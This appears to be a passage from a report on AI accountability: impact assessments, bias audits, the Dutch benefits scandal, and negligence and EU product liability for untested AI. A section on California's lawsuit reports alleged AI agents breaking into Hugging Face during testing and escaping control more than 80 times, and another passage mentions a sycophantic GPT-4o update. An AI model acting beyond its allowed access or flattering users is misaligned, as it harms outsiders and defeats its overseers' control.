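Face recognition has improved since 2020, so Rite Aid's error rate is a poor guide to current software. But a buyer of any product could fail to ask the supplier for accuracy figures. In the EU, a private shop that used face recognition as Rite Aid did would today need a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), but it would not have to do a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), even after December 2027.

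### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare. From 2013 until the end of the decade, it used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials received no explanation of why an application had scored highly. One of the model's risk indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

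Anyone assessing the effect on equality would have had to ask why the tax authority used nationality, since foreign citizens living lawfully in the Netherlands could also receive the allowance. The Dutch data protection authority later found that the tax authority did not need this information to assess risk, and that using it was discriminatory. The tax authority had also kept records it did not need of the second nationality of about 1.4 million Dutch citizens.

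The assessors would also have had to examine what happened to an application after it was scored. When officials found a fault, even one as minor as a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, the authority often demanded the whole year's allowance back. Many parents owed tens of thousands of euros. Some lost their jobs, homes or marriages. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

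It is not known how many of the affected parents came under suspicion because of the model. Officials picked out many families in other ways, notably by investigating everyone who used a particular childminding agency. The harsh repayment rule came from the authorities' reading of the law. Youth services took more than 2,000 children of affected parents into care, but Statistics Netherlands found no evidence that the scandal had made this more likely. Because of the model, more foreign parents entered a process that could ruin them over a small mistake.

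The cabinet resigned in January 2021, and the government promised each victim at least €30,000. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 for its use of nationality data. In 2022 it fined the tax authority another €3.7 million over a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters, which held data on about 270,000 people. Of that second fine, €450,000 was for waiting more than a year to ask the tax authority's own data protection officer for advice on the blacklist's data protection impact assessment. The tax authority, a public body, paid both fines to the state.

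### How often organisations comply, and how well

The most detailed evidence on compulsory checks by organisations that use AI comes from New York City's Local Law 144. The yearly bias audit it requires is narrower than an impact assessment because it only compares how a tool treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities.

*Null Compliance* (2024) found that only 18 of 391 employers (5%) had posted an audit, and 13 had posted the required notice to applicants. In late 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for these documents as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted the notice. Most of the employers sampled hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not reflect warehouse or shop work.

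The researchers call a missing audit "null compliance" rather than a breach because employers decide whether the law covers their tools. The law covers a tool if it substantially assists or replaces human judgment, so two employers using identical software can reach opposite conclusions. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

In the audits that employers posted, only nine of the 386 ratios comparing groups' selection rates fell below the four-fifths mark of 0.8. But auditors had told other researchers that many tools on the market fall below it, and that some clients paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Although the law sets no minimum ratio, a low one could help a rejected applicant sue. The study found one employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8, for unknown reasons.

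In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. Of these, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier result, because a single low ratio among dozens is enough for an audit to be counted.

Missing data was a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no race or sex on file. Suppose a tool selected 200 of 400 Black applicants, or 50%, and 55% of the group it selected most often. The ratio of the two rates is 0.91. If another 100 applicants of unknown race were all Black and the tool rejected every one, the true rate would be 200 ÷ 500, or 40%, and the ratio 0.73. If it selected all of them, the ratio would be 1.09. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that, in the worst case, 70% of the reported ratios could be below 0.8. When they assumed that applicants with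 missing data resembled the others, the figure was 28%.

Some audits had little connection with the employer's own hiring. The law allows auditors to pool data from several employers, and readers often could not tell how much came from the employer that posted the report. It also allows invented test data when there is too little real data. In one case, the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, so the scores were no evidence of how the tool treated real people.

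The city did little to correct this. New York State's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. The staff also called the city's hotline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

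Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised better handling of complaints and closer reviews, but declined to investigate why so few people complain or to look systematically for unreported violations. Timko and Schmidt work for a firm that sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. Even so, the refusals they describe leave the main weakness in place, because rejected applicants who do not know about the tool will not call the hotline.

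Evidence from Europe is thinner and relies more on what organisations report about themselves. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government bodies about their use of AI. They reported 433 systems and had not assessed the risks of more than half of those in use, although the benefits scandal several years earlier had given the country more reason than most to check. FRA interviewed providers, deployers and experts in several EU countries for a 2025 report and found that many did not know how to assess risks to fundamental rights systematically. Interviews cannot show how common the problem is, but they suggest that some poor assessments come from inexperience rather than evasion. The Commission's template could help inexperienced organisations.

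### Colorado drops the requirement

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have made it the first US state to require private deployers to carry out impact assessments for AI used in hiring, lending, housing and other important decisions, but the legislature repealed the Act weeks before it was due to take effect. Morrison Foerster (2026), a law firm, explains that the replacement removes the requirements for impact assessments and risk management programmes, as well as the duty to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by algorithms. The new law will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

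The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces the assessments with more information for people about their own cases. A deployer must tell people that it uses an automated system to influence an important decision. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the system played. The person can then ask which software was used, correct wrong data, and request a review by someone with the authority to overturn the decision, although only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Deployers must keep records for three years.

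The woman who scored 58 would be better off in some ways under this law than under Article 27. She would learn that software had scored her and who made it, and perhaps get a recruiter to read her résumé. But nobody would have had to check beforehand which applicants the cut-off excludes, and she could not detect a gap between groups from her own file. The software firm must tell the retailer about known risks and limitations, but it will know of very few if it has done very little testing.

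Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) says in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the attorney general plans to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". The Chamber wants a binding twelve-month delay instead, because a statement of intent gives companies no guarantee.

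California instead uses its privacy regulations to require many larger businesses to assess the risks of using automated systems for significant decisions. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, notes that California's specific rules on such systems take effect on the same day as Colorado's law, and that many systems may fall outside them because the underlying privacy statute covers only certain businesses.

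### Whether assessments change decisions

Companies that object to these duties often call them paperwork, and some evidence supports this criticism. A New York employer can post an audit based on random numbers. A council could fill in the Commission's form after buying a fraud-scoring system and change nothing. The Dutch blacklist had a data protection impact assessment, but the officer who should have advised on it learned of it more than a year late.

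But an assessment can stop a project. Amsterdam spent several years developing a model to identify welfare applications that needed investigation, hoping to avoid another benefits scandal. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reported the case in 2025. Early tests showed that the model wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others, so the developers adjusted the training data. A council representing welfare recipients still objected to the whole idea. In 2023 the city tried the model on real applications for three months. The model was now biased mainly against Dutch nationals and women, and it did no better than the city's caseworkers, so the city abandoned it.

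In Amsterdam, unlike at the New York employers, officials tested the model on live cases, compared it with the existing method and heard from people who opposed it, and politicians who could cancel the project saw the results during the trial. A form completed by a compliance officer after the purchase would have included none of these steps. But Amsterdam is only one city and was under unusual public pressure, and projects that an assessment should have stopped seldom attract the same attention.

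The best evidence on independence comes from pollution control. In Gujarat, India, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment run with the state regulator. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the regulator assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and sent other inspectors to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

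The effect of a fraud score on a family is harder to measure again than the smoke from a chimney, but someone independent could recalculate selection rates from an employer's records, or phone fifty of the council's 1,760 honest households and ask what happened to their rent. New York's Comptroller did something similar on a small scale and found 17 potential violations where the city had found one.

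Another advantage of research funding is timing. Under Mantelero's checklist, if a proposal that uses AI lacks an assessment, ethics reviewers should ask for one before the researchers receive any money. Article 27 also has the right timing, since the council must finish its FRIA before it first uses the score. But the council does the assessment itself, and although it must send the results to the supervising authority, it does not have to wait for a reply.

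## Negligence claims over poor testing

If no check catches a fault in time, the person it injures can try to sue, usually for negligence. According to Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, a claimant in the United States has to prove that the company owed her a duty of care, that it breached the duty, and that the breach injured her. She has to show that her case is more likely true than not. States word these elements differently, and English law has much the same ones.

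The care home resident who lay on the floor with a broken hip would have one of the stronger negligence claims. The alarm software ranked her call near the bottom of the list, and its supplier had never tested it on recordings of people who had fallen. Suppose the night on the floor also damaged her kidneys.

### Duty and damage

The care home plainly owes the resident a duty of care. The supplier probably owes her one too, although she bought nothing from it. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), a woman said she had fallen ill after drinking ginger beer that a friend had bought her, from a bottle with a snail in it. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that a manufacturer owes a duty to the people who will consume its product. A court could easily extend this to a company that knows frail people will depend on its software. In the United States, according to Fathom, an AI policy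 group, negligence generally governs claims over intangible services, and many courts have recently applied it to apps and algorithms, though the law is still changing.

The applicant who scored 58 is in a much weaker position because she has lost only a chance of earning wages. Bristows' *Can AI be sued?* explains that English law generally allows a negligence claim for economic loss only where one party has voluntarily assumed responsibility to the other, and the software firm never dealt with her. Similarly, if a false face recognition match led shop staff in England to search a child, as happened at Rite Aid in the United States, the child could not recover damages in negligence for distress or humiliation alone. Negligence therefore protects life and bodily integrity much better than it protects equality or privacy.

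Someone who loses money by relying on a company's chatbot may have a stronger claim. Whittaker reports the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view that a company will generally be liable for negligent misrepresentation if it presented the chatbot as communicating on its behalf. A customer whose bank's chatbot misstates the fee for leaving a mortgage early could bring this kind of claim.

### How much testing is reasonable

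No company can run every possible test. To decide whether a company breached its duty, a court asks what a reasonable company in its position would have done, and looks at industry practice, known risks and cost.

If most makers of alarm software test it on recorded falls, a supplier that does not will struggle to defend itself. But a company cannot always excuse a missing test by showing that its competitors skip it too. In the American case *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because neither had a working radio to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners provided radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. English courts give more weight to common practice when they judge professionals. A doctor is not usually negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have done the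 same, provided their opinion has a logical basis.

Claimants can also cite risks that the industry already knows about. Corporate Compliance Insights' *Negligence AI can courts keep up* lists bias, false output, changes in data, misuse and over-reliance among them. Claimants may also use a company's own AI policy as evidence of the care it should have taken. If the alarm supplier's policy promised realistic trials before every launch, the resident's lawyers would ask for the results. The company might delete the promise to avoid this, but it would still have to meet whatever standard a court thought reasonable.

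For cost, American courts sometimes use a formula that Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about an unattended barge that broke loose and sank. A company is careless if it fails to take a precaution whose cost, *B*, is less than the probability of the loss, *P*, multiplied by its size, *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

If a test costs $200,000 and skipping it leaves a 1% chance of a $50 million loss, the expected loss from skipping it is 0.01 × $50 million, or $500,000. The test costs less than half of that, so a company that skipped it would look careless.

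This assumes the test would certainly prevent the loss. If it had a 70% chance of doing so, it would save $350,000 on average and still be worth running. Below 40%, it would cost more than it saved. The formula also shows when a company may stop testing. A second, independent test with the same 70% chance could reduce only the remaining $150,000 of expected loss, so it would save $105,000, about half its price.

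The right numbers are hard to find. A company that has never tested its product has little basis for saying that the risk is 1% rather than 0.1%, and at 0.1% the expected loss is only $50,000. After an accident, almost any risk looks as though it should have been obvious, so courts have to ask what the company could have known beforehand. They may also have to consider the harm caused by delay, including harm to people who would have benefited from an earlier launch.

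English judges weigh similar factors without a formula. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman on a road where balls had landed only about six times in thirty years, and the House of Lords did not hold the club liable. But in *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* (1967), a shipping case, the Privy Council held that a reasonable person does not ignore even a small risk of serious damage if the risk is easy to remove. Testing with recorded alarms would take only an afternoon, so the supplier would have trouble justifying its failure to do it.

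### Proving that a test would have prevented the harm

The resident's hardest task may be causation, because a test that nobody ran did not injure her directly. She has to reconstruct what would have happened if the supplier had taken proper care:

1. A reasonable supplier would have run a particular kind of test.
2. That test would have revealed the fault.
3. The finding would have changed the release or use of the software in time to help her.

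How the resident describes the fault could decide whether she passes the second step. If the software wrongly ranks one genuine call in a thousand, apparently at random, a test of 500 calls has about a 39% chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰) of including even one error, and a test of 1,000 calls has a 63% chance. The resident would therefore lose if a reasonable supplier would have tested only 500 calls, because the test would probably have missed the fault. This makes rare faults harder to sue over, even when they cause deaths.

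She would do better to show that the software nearly always fails on quiet voices, and that anyone testing alarms for frail people would include such voices. A few dozen recordings of them would then have exposed the fault.

The third step also limits what she can recover. The supplier would owe her compensation only for harm that the delay caused, including the kidney damage but not the broken hip. If her kidneys had already been failing and faster help would have made no difference, she would recover nothing for them. In *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1969), a casualty doctor carelessly failed to examine a man who had drunk tea containing arsenic. The man died, but his widow lost her claim because treatment would have come too late to save him.

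It seems unfair to make a claimant prove what a test would have shown when the best evidence is missing because the supplier failed to test. English courts can partly allow for this. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), a seaman claimed for hearing loss against an employer that had never measured the noise on its ships. The Court of Appeal said judges in such cases should view the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. California's Supreme Court went further in *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), after a father and son drowned in a motel pool with no witnesses. The law required a lifeguard or a warning sign, and the motel had provided neither, so the court made the motel prove that its failure had not caused the deaths. Neither case was about software, but a claimant could ask a court to treat missing test records the same way.

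### A company that would have ignored the result

The supplier might admit that a test would have revealed the fault but argue that it would have released the software anyway. English courts can deal with this argument by applying a medical case, *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997).

A two-year-old boy in hospital was having trouble breathing. A nurse called a doctor, who did not come, and the boy later suffered cardiac arrest and severe brain damage. The health authority accepted that the doctor had breached her duty by failing to attend or send someone else. A breathing tube would have prevented the damage, but the doctor said she would not have inserted one even if she had come. The House of Lords considered whether she would have inserted the tube and, if not, whether leaving it out would also have been negligent. The boy's family lost because the trial judge had believed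 her and a responsible body of medical opinion supported leaving the tube out.

Under this rule, a defendant cannot escape liability by saying it would have followed one careless act with another. If no reasonable supplier would have sold alarm software it knew did not respond to quiet voices, the resident can prove causation even if this supplier would have sold it.

The rule helps her much less if reasonable companies could have disagreed about how to respond to the test result. Before OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, some of its experts tried the model by hand and felt that its behaviour was slightly off. A company that had skipped such trials could plausibly argue that so vague a finding would not have stopped a reasonable company from releasing the update.

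Reconstructing what would have happened is harder when one company should have run the test and another would have had to act on the result. If the model developer should have discovered the weakness with quiet voices and warned the supplier, the resident would need evidence that the supplier would have responded. That is far from certain. British police chiefs, for example, raised their face recognition threshold after learning of the software's bias, then lowered it a month later.

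### When several companies contribute

Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's breach. This question can produce an absurd result when several companies are at fault.

Suppose the alarm software alerts staff to calls that score at least 60, and the resident's call should have scored 70. The developer's model takes off 6 points because she speaks quietly. The supplier's noise filter takes off another 6, and so does a setting chosen by the home, so her call scores 52. If any one company had tested for its own fault and fixed it, the score would have been 58, still too low. Each company could therefore say that its own care would have changed nothing, although if only one of the faults had existed, the call would have scored 64 and she would have had a prompt visit.

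In its final Legal Statement, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce added a way around this problem. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that English courts sometimes ask only whether a breach "materially contributed to the damage". This approach applies when several parties each breached a duty and contributed to a single harm, but no contribution was necessary or sufficient by itself. Courts already use it in industrial disease and clinical negligence cases, and the Taskforce sees no reason in principle why they could not extend it to AI. Whittaker adds that courts could also draw on the *Fairchild* exception, which lets some claimants prove only that a defendant materially increased the risk. It arose from a case in which workers had breathed asbestos dust at several employers and could not show whose dust had caused their cancer. Courts have kept the exception narrow, so the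 resident could not count on it.

A claim can also succeed when the model is opaque. The Justice Speakers Institute, a legal education organisation, points out that courts already handle complicated causes, such as chemical exposure and the side effects of drugs, without a perfect explanation of what happened. If repeated tests showed that the model scored quiet calls too low, the resident would not need to show why it scored her as it did. But she would need access to the software and an expert to test it, which could cost more than her claim is worth.

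### The Taskforce's Legal Statement

The Taskforce published the statement on 7 July 2026, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The statement does not bind courts, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes that English judges have adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts. Very few cases about harm from AI have reached the courts, so judges will probably find the new statement useful.

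According to Whittaker, the Taskforce concludes that developers of narrowly targeted applications and careless users of AI are likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. The alarm supplier and the care home would fall into these groups. In most circumstances, the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses of it.

According to the Taskforce, developers and deployers are also unlikely to be liable when a bad actor deliberately misuses their AI, unless it was obviously dangerous. They are likely to be liable for harm that AI causes while acting autonomously, unless the harm was unforeseeable. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* summarises the panel's view that a developer becomes more likely to be liable as its system does more without human input. More of the liability risk could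 therefore move from deployers to developers as agents take over work from people.

An injured person can share the blame too. Mishcon de Reya cites the Taskforce's example of someone who follows an AI-planned driving route despite knowing that it is hazardous and that a safer route exists. A court would probably reduce that person's damages. The care home resident did nothing similar, since she did not choose the software or know how it worked.

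#### Duties that an organisation cannot hand over

An AI system is not a legal person, so nobody can be vicariously liable for it as an employer is for an employee. An employer can still be liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly.

Some organisations also owe duties that they cannot delegate. Employers must provide a safe system of work, and a hospital must see that its patients receive careful treatment, whoever provides it. If an NHS trust used a diagnostic tool that missed a tumour, it could not escape liability by blaming the company that built the tool. Mishcon de Reya reports the Taskforce's view that an organisation with such a duty is likely to be liable even if it was not careless in allowing the use of AI.

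This could spare a patient from having to find out which company skipped which test. The outcome is less clear if every company was careful. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a pupil suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by contractors. The Supreme Court held that the council's duty extended to how the contractors did their work, but the pupil still had to prove that somebody had been careless. If a tool fails despite proper testing, a hospital could argue that nobody was careless.

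#### Professionals

Doctors, lawyers, architects and other professionals must use reasonable skill and care, including when they use AI. Whittaker says a professional could fall short by using AI inappropriately, choosing an unsuitable model, failing to investigate it properly, or failing to test or validate its output effectively. A surveyor who valued houses with an AI tool without ever comparing its figures with recent sale prices would risk a negligence claim. Mishcon de Reya expects guidance from professional bodies, such as the one for surveyors, to influence what courts require.

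A professional could also be negligent for failing to use AI when a competent colleague would have used it. For example, a radiologist might face a claim for relying on an untested tool or for refusing a proven one. Testing a tool properly before deciding whether to use it would help the radiologist answer either claim.

#### What the statement leaves out

Lavy and colleagues exclude data protection, the use of AI by public authorities, intellectual property, competition claims, economic torts and the formation of contracts by AI. They therefore leave out some of the uses of AI that most affect people's rights, including police face recognition and a council's fraud scores.

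The Taskforce covers product liability but acknowledges that the UK's law on liability without fault probably does not cover pure software. For now, someone injured by a faulty program will therefore often have to prove negligence.

### Is the Taskforce too generous to model developers?

The Taskforce's conclusion about general-purpose models depends partly on whether either of its two conditions is enough or both must be met. According to Whittaker's summary of the final statement, developers are unlikely to be liable for uses that are unforeseeable *or* insufficiently tested. Bristows described the draft more narrowly, saying that developers are unlikely to owe a duty when someone uses the model for an unforeseeable purpose *and* a downstream company has not tested it sufficiently.

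The difference matters in a case like the health chatbot whose provider tested it only on exam questions. Any model developer can foresee that people will ask about chest pain. The provider's poor testing might protect the developer on the broader reading, but it would not on the narrower one. Whittaker also writes that a developer's liability will depend on whether particular uses were foreseeable, which fits the narrower reading better.

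There is a good case for limiting developers' liability, since they cannot test every use that their customers will find. The law has also long taken account of whether someone else could check a product before it reached the consumer. In *Donoghue*, the manufacturer's duty applied to goods that would reach the consumer with no reasonable possibility of such a check. The ginger beer was sealed in an opaque bottle, but a service provider can run thousands of trials on a model before selling anything.

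But later courts have asked whether the manufacturer could reasonably expect an examination that would reveal the defect. The mere opportunity to examine a product is not enough to excuse the manufacturer. In practice, only the developer can see some faults, such as those in the training data. If the developer should have found such a fault, it is hard to see why it should be excused because a customer failed to run a test that would have missed the fault anyway.

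The argument that a harm was unforeseeable should also protect developers less each year. A company that sells access to a language model in 2026 should expect employers to screen résumés with it and patients to ask it for advice. English courts generally require the kind of harm to have been foreseeable, but not the exact way it happened.

In March, before the final statement, Cross (2026) reported in *Clearer guidance needed on AI harms* that the Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, welcomed the Taskforce's project but said the law on AI harm needed more clarity. The final statement has only partly provided that clarity. A developer still cannot tell in advance which uses a court would call foreseeable, or how much testing by its customers would be sufficient. The answers depend on the facts, and judges will have little to compare those facts with until more cases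 reach trial.

The American legal scholar Ramakrishnan puts more weight on developers' own conduct. He defends negligence, with qualifications, as a way to govern how general-purpose models are developed and released. He thinks tort law will largely have to control the risk of physical injury from these models while advance regulation remains weak. His argument is strongest for faults that originate in the model, because the developer decides whether to release it.

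### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face during an evaluation in July. The case concerns harm from the testing itself, and the people at risk had no connection with OpenAI's products.

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than negligence. The state therefore does not have to prove that a breach of duty injured a particular person. It wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and pay civil penalties. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta also wants the company to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky.

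Much of the complaint nevertheless resembles a negligence case. Bonta alleges that the incident was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He says the company removed safeguards for its experiments, broke its own policies, and ignored or missed warning signs in the preceding weeks. OpenAI has said it learned of the break-in only when Hugging Face told it, days later. According to the complaint, the company has admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta also accuses it of misleading the public about its safeguards and withholding details from his investigators. No court has ruled on these allegations.

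OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the incident OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. He added that the company would continue to work with the attorney general's office.

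In a negligence case, OpenAI could use the point about other labs as evidence that it met the standard of its industry. A claimant could reply that a problem known to every lab was foreseeable, and that a whole industry can take too little care, as in *The T.J. Hooper*. OpenAI's later improvements would be of limited use to the claimant, because US courts generally do not let claimants use repairs made after an accident to prove negligence.

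In *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other non-profits use the same unfair competition law to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies.

Other cases may let courts apply negligence law directly. Two of the ten counts in Florida's suit against OpenAI are for negligence, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed for an individual, pleads negligent design, negligent failure to warn and "negligent undertaking". Under the last of these, someone who takes on a task to protect others can be liable for doing it carelessly. If a court accepted that theory for safety testing, a developer that had promised to test for a danger might be liable for testing badly, even if it had no duty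 to test before promising.

### Who is exposed at each stage

For a physical injury, a claimant will usually find it easiest to sue the organisation closest to her and hardest to sue the model developer:

| Organisation | Most exposed when | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | It should have found a fault that its customers could not, and the harmful use was foreseeable; or its own tests harm outsiders | Nobody could have foreseen the use, or the service provider should have tested it |
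| Service provider | Its product fails at the job it was sold for, and an ordinary test would have shown this | A reasonable test would have missed the fault, or the deployer misused the product |
| Deployer | It uses the system carelessly, ignores warnings, or owes a duty that it cannot delegate | It reasonably relied on the supplier, though this will not help if its duty cannot be delegated |

The care home resident could sue the home and the supplier together, and a court could divide the cost of compensating her between them. She would have a realistic claim against the model developer only if she could show that the weakness with quiet voices came from the model and that the developer should have found it. The applicant who scored 58 probably has no negligence claim against any of the three companies in her case, however poor their testing was, because she lost only money and none of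 them had assumed responsibility for her.

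## Product liability claims over untested AI

To win in negligence, the care home resident has to show what a careful supplier would have done. In a product liability claim, the court would decide whether the alarm software itself was safe enough. These claims usually involve strict liability, which does not depend on proof of carelessness, so a supplier would be liable for injuries caused by unsafe software even if it had tested the software for months. Failing to test would not make the supplier liable if the software was safe.

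### What testing records can still prove

Suppose the software misses one genuine call in a thousand, apparently at random. The resident could lose a negligence claim, because a reasonable supplier might have tested only 500 calls and found no misses. In a strict liability claim, the court would instead decide whether missing one call in a thousand is safe enough. If residents make 25 genuine calls a night, the software will miss about nine a year. The supplier could argue that two members of staff covering forty rooms used to miss fifty a year, but it would need test results to show that its software did better.

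Testing records also help show whether a company should have warned people. In the United States, inadequate warnings can make a product defective, and companies generally have to warn of risks they knew about or should have discovered. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law often influence US courts, says in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) that a seller is responsible for knowing what reasonable testing would reveal. A company therefore cannot avoid the duty to warn by not testing, and its conduct is again relevant to whether it is liable.

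Companies also need test records, because a supplier that says a fault arose later, or that nobody could have found it, will struggle to prove this without dated results.

### The EU's revised Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the revised Product Liability Directive, includes software in its definition of a product. Lawyers had disagreed over whether software was a product under the 1985 rules it replaces. Member states must put the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that companies first supply or put into service on or after that date.

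Under the preamble to the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), software is a product whether it runs on a device or customers reach it over the internet, and anyone the AI Act calls a provider of an AI system is a manufacturer. Information is not a product. In *VI v Krone* (2021), decided under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot provider might argue that a wrong dose recommended by its chatbot is also just bad information. A patient could reply that the fault lies in the program that produced it.

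Software already on the market stays under the old rules, but a major change can bring it under the new ones. If the alarm supplier released an update in 2027 that let the software dismiss calls without telling staff, a court could treat the updated version as a new product.

#### Who counts as a manufacturer

A company is a manufacturer if it develops a product, has someone else develop it, or sells it under its own name. The alarm supplier is therefore the manufacturer of the whole service, even if it rents the model inside it, and is liable for a defect in that model as well as for its own mistakes.

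The model developer can also be liable, as the maker of a defective component, and the resident could claim full compensation from either company. The developer has a defence if it proves that the defect came from the design of the alarm service or from the supplier's instructions. A general-purpose model probably counts as a component, because the Directive defines a component as any item, "whether tangible or intangible", that is part of a product or connected to it. The developer might argue otherwise, since the preamble mentions AI systems but not models.

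Free and open-source software is exempt if its maker supplies it outside commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a paid product takes on liability for the software's defects. Supplying software in exchange for personal data generally counts as commercial, so a free app that collects data for advertising would not qualify.

A deployer can become a manufacturer by building software for its own business or by substantially modifying someone else's, but not by only using what it buys. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, as many AI developers are, the injured person can also sue the product's importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU.

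### What makes software defective

A product is defective if it is less safe than the law requires or than the public can rightly expect. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable uses, the needs of the intended users, and any ability to keep learning after release. A product meant to prevent harm can be defective because it fails to do so, and the preamble gives a smoke alarm as an example. The care home software has a similar purpose, and its main users are frail people who cannot shout.

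Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. European Union legislators wrote that a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect, and that foreseeable use includes lapses of concentration and the predictable behaviour of children. A health chatbot with "not medical advice" above every answer could still be defective if patients would foreseeably rely on it when deciding whether to go to hospital.

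A better version does not in itself make the earlier one defective, so a supplier can release an improvement without conceding a claim. Courts may find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proved defective. If they applied this to software, one resident's successful claim could help people in every home that used the same version, although the supplier might object that the homes had chosen different settings.

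### Getting the evidence

The resident must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, Article 9 lets her ask the court to order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees them. The supplier may have to compile new documents, and the court can require it to present technical evidence in a form people can understand.

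Article 10 then requires the court to make certain presumptions, which the company can try to rebut:

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose relevant evidence as required | Defect |
| The product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | Defect |
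| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causation |
| Proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both |

The last presumption matters most for opaque models. According to the preamble, a claimant does not have to explain an AI system's characteristics or how they make causation harder to prove. The resident might show that the software had ranked several other quiet calls too low and that her kidneys had been healthy before that night. If the supplier had tested the software on 3,000 varied recordings of quiet calls without a failure, it could argue that the failure rate was probably below 0.1% and that something else had gone wrong.

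A supplier that never tested its product can't cite test results in its defence, but it also has none to hand over. The disclosure duty in Article 9 covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so a careless company could be harder to sue than a rival that found a fault and recorded it. The presumption of defect partly corrects this, because it would probably apply to a company that broke a legal duty to test. However, the EU has postponed the AI Act's testing duties for listed high-risk systems until December 2027. For products sold before then, claimants will often have no such duty to cite, so the delay weakens compensation claims as well as regulation.

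### Faults that nobody could have discovered

Under the development risk defence in Article 11, a company is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced accessible knowledge, regardless of what the company itself knew. A supplier that never tested its product on quiet voices could not use this defence if a published method would have revealed the weakness.

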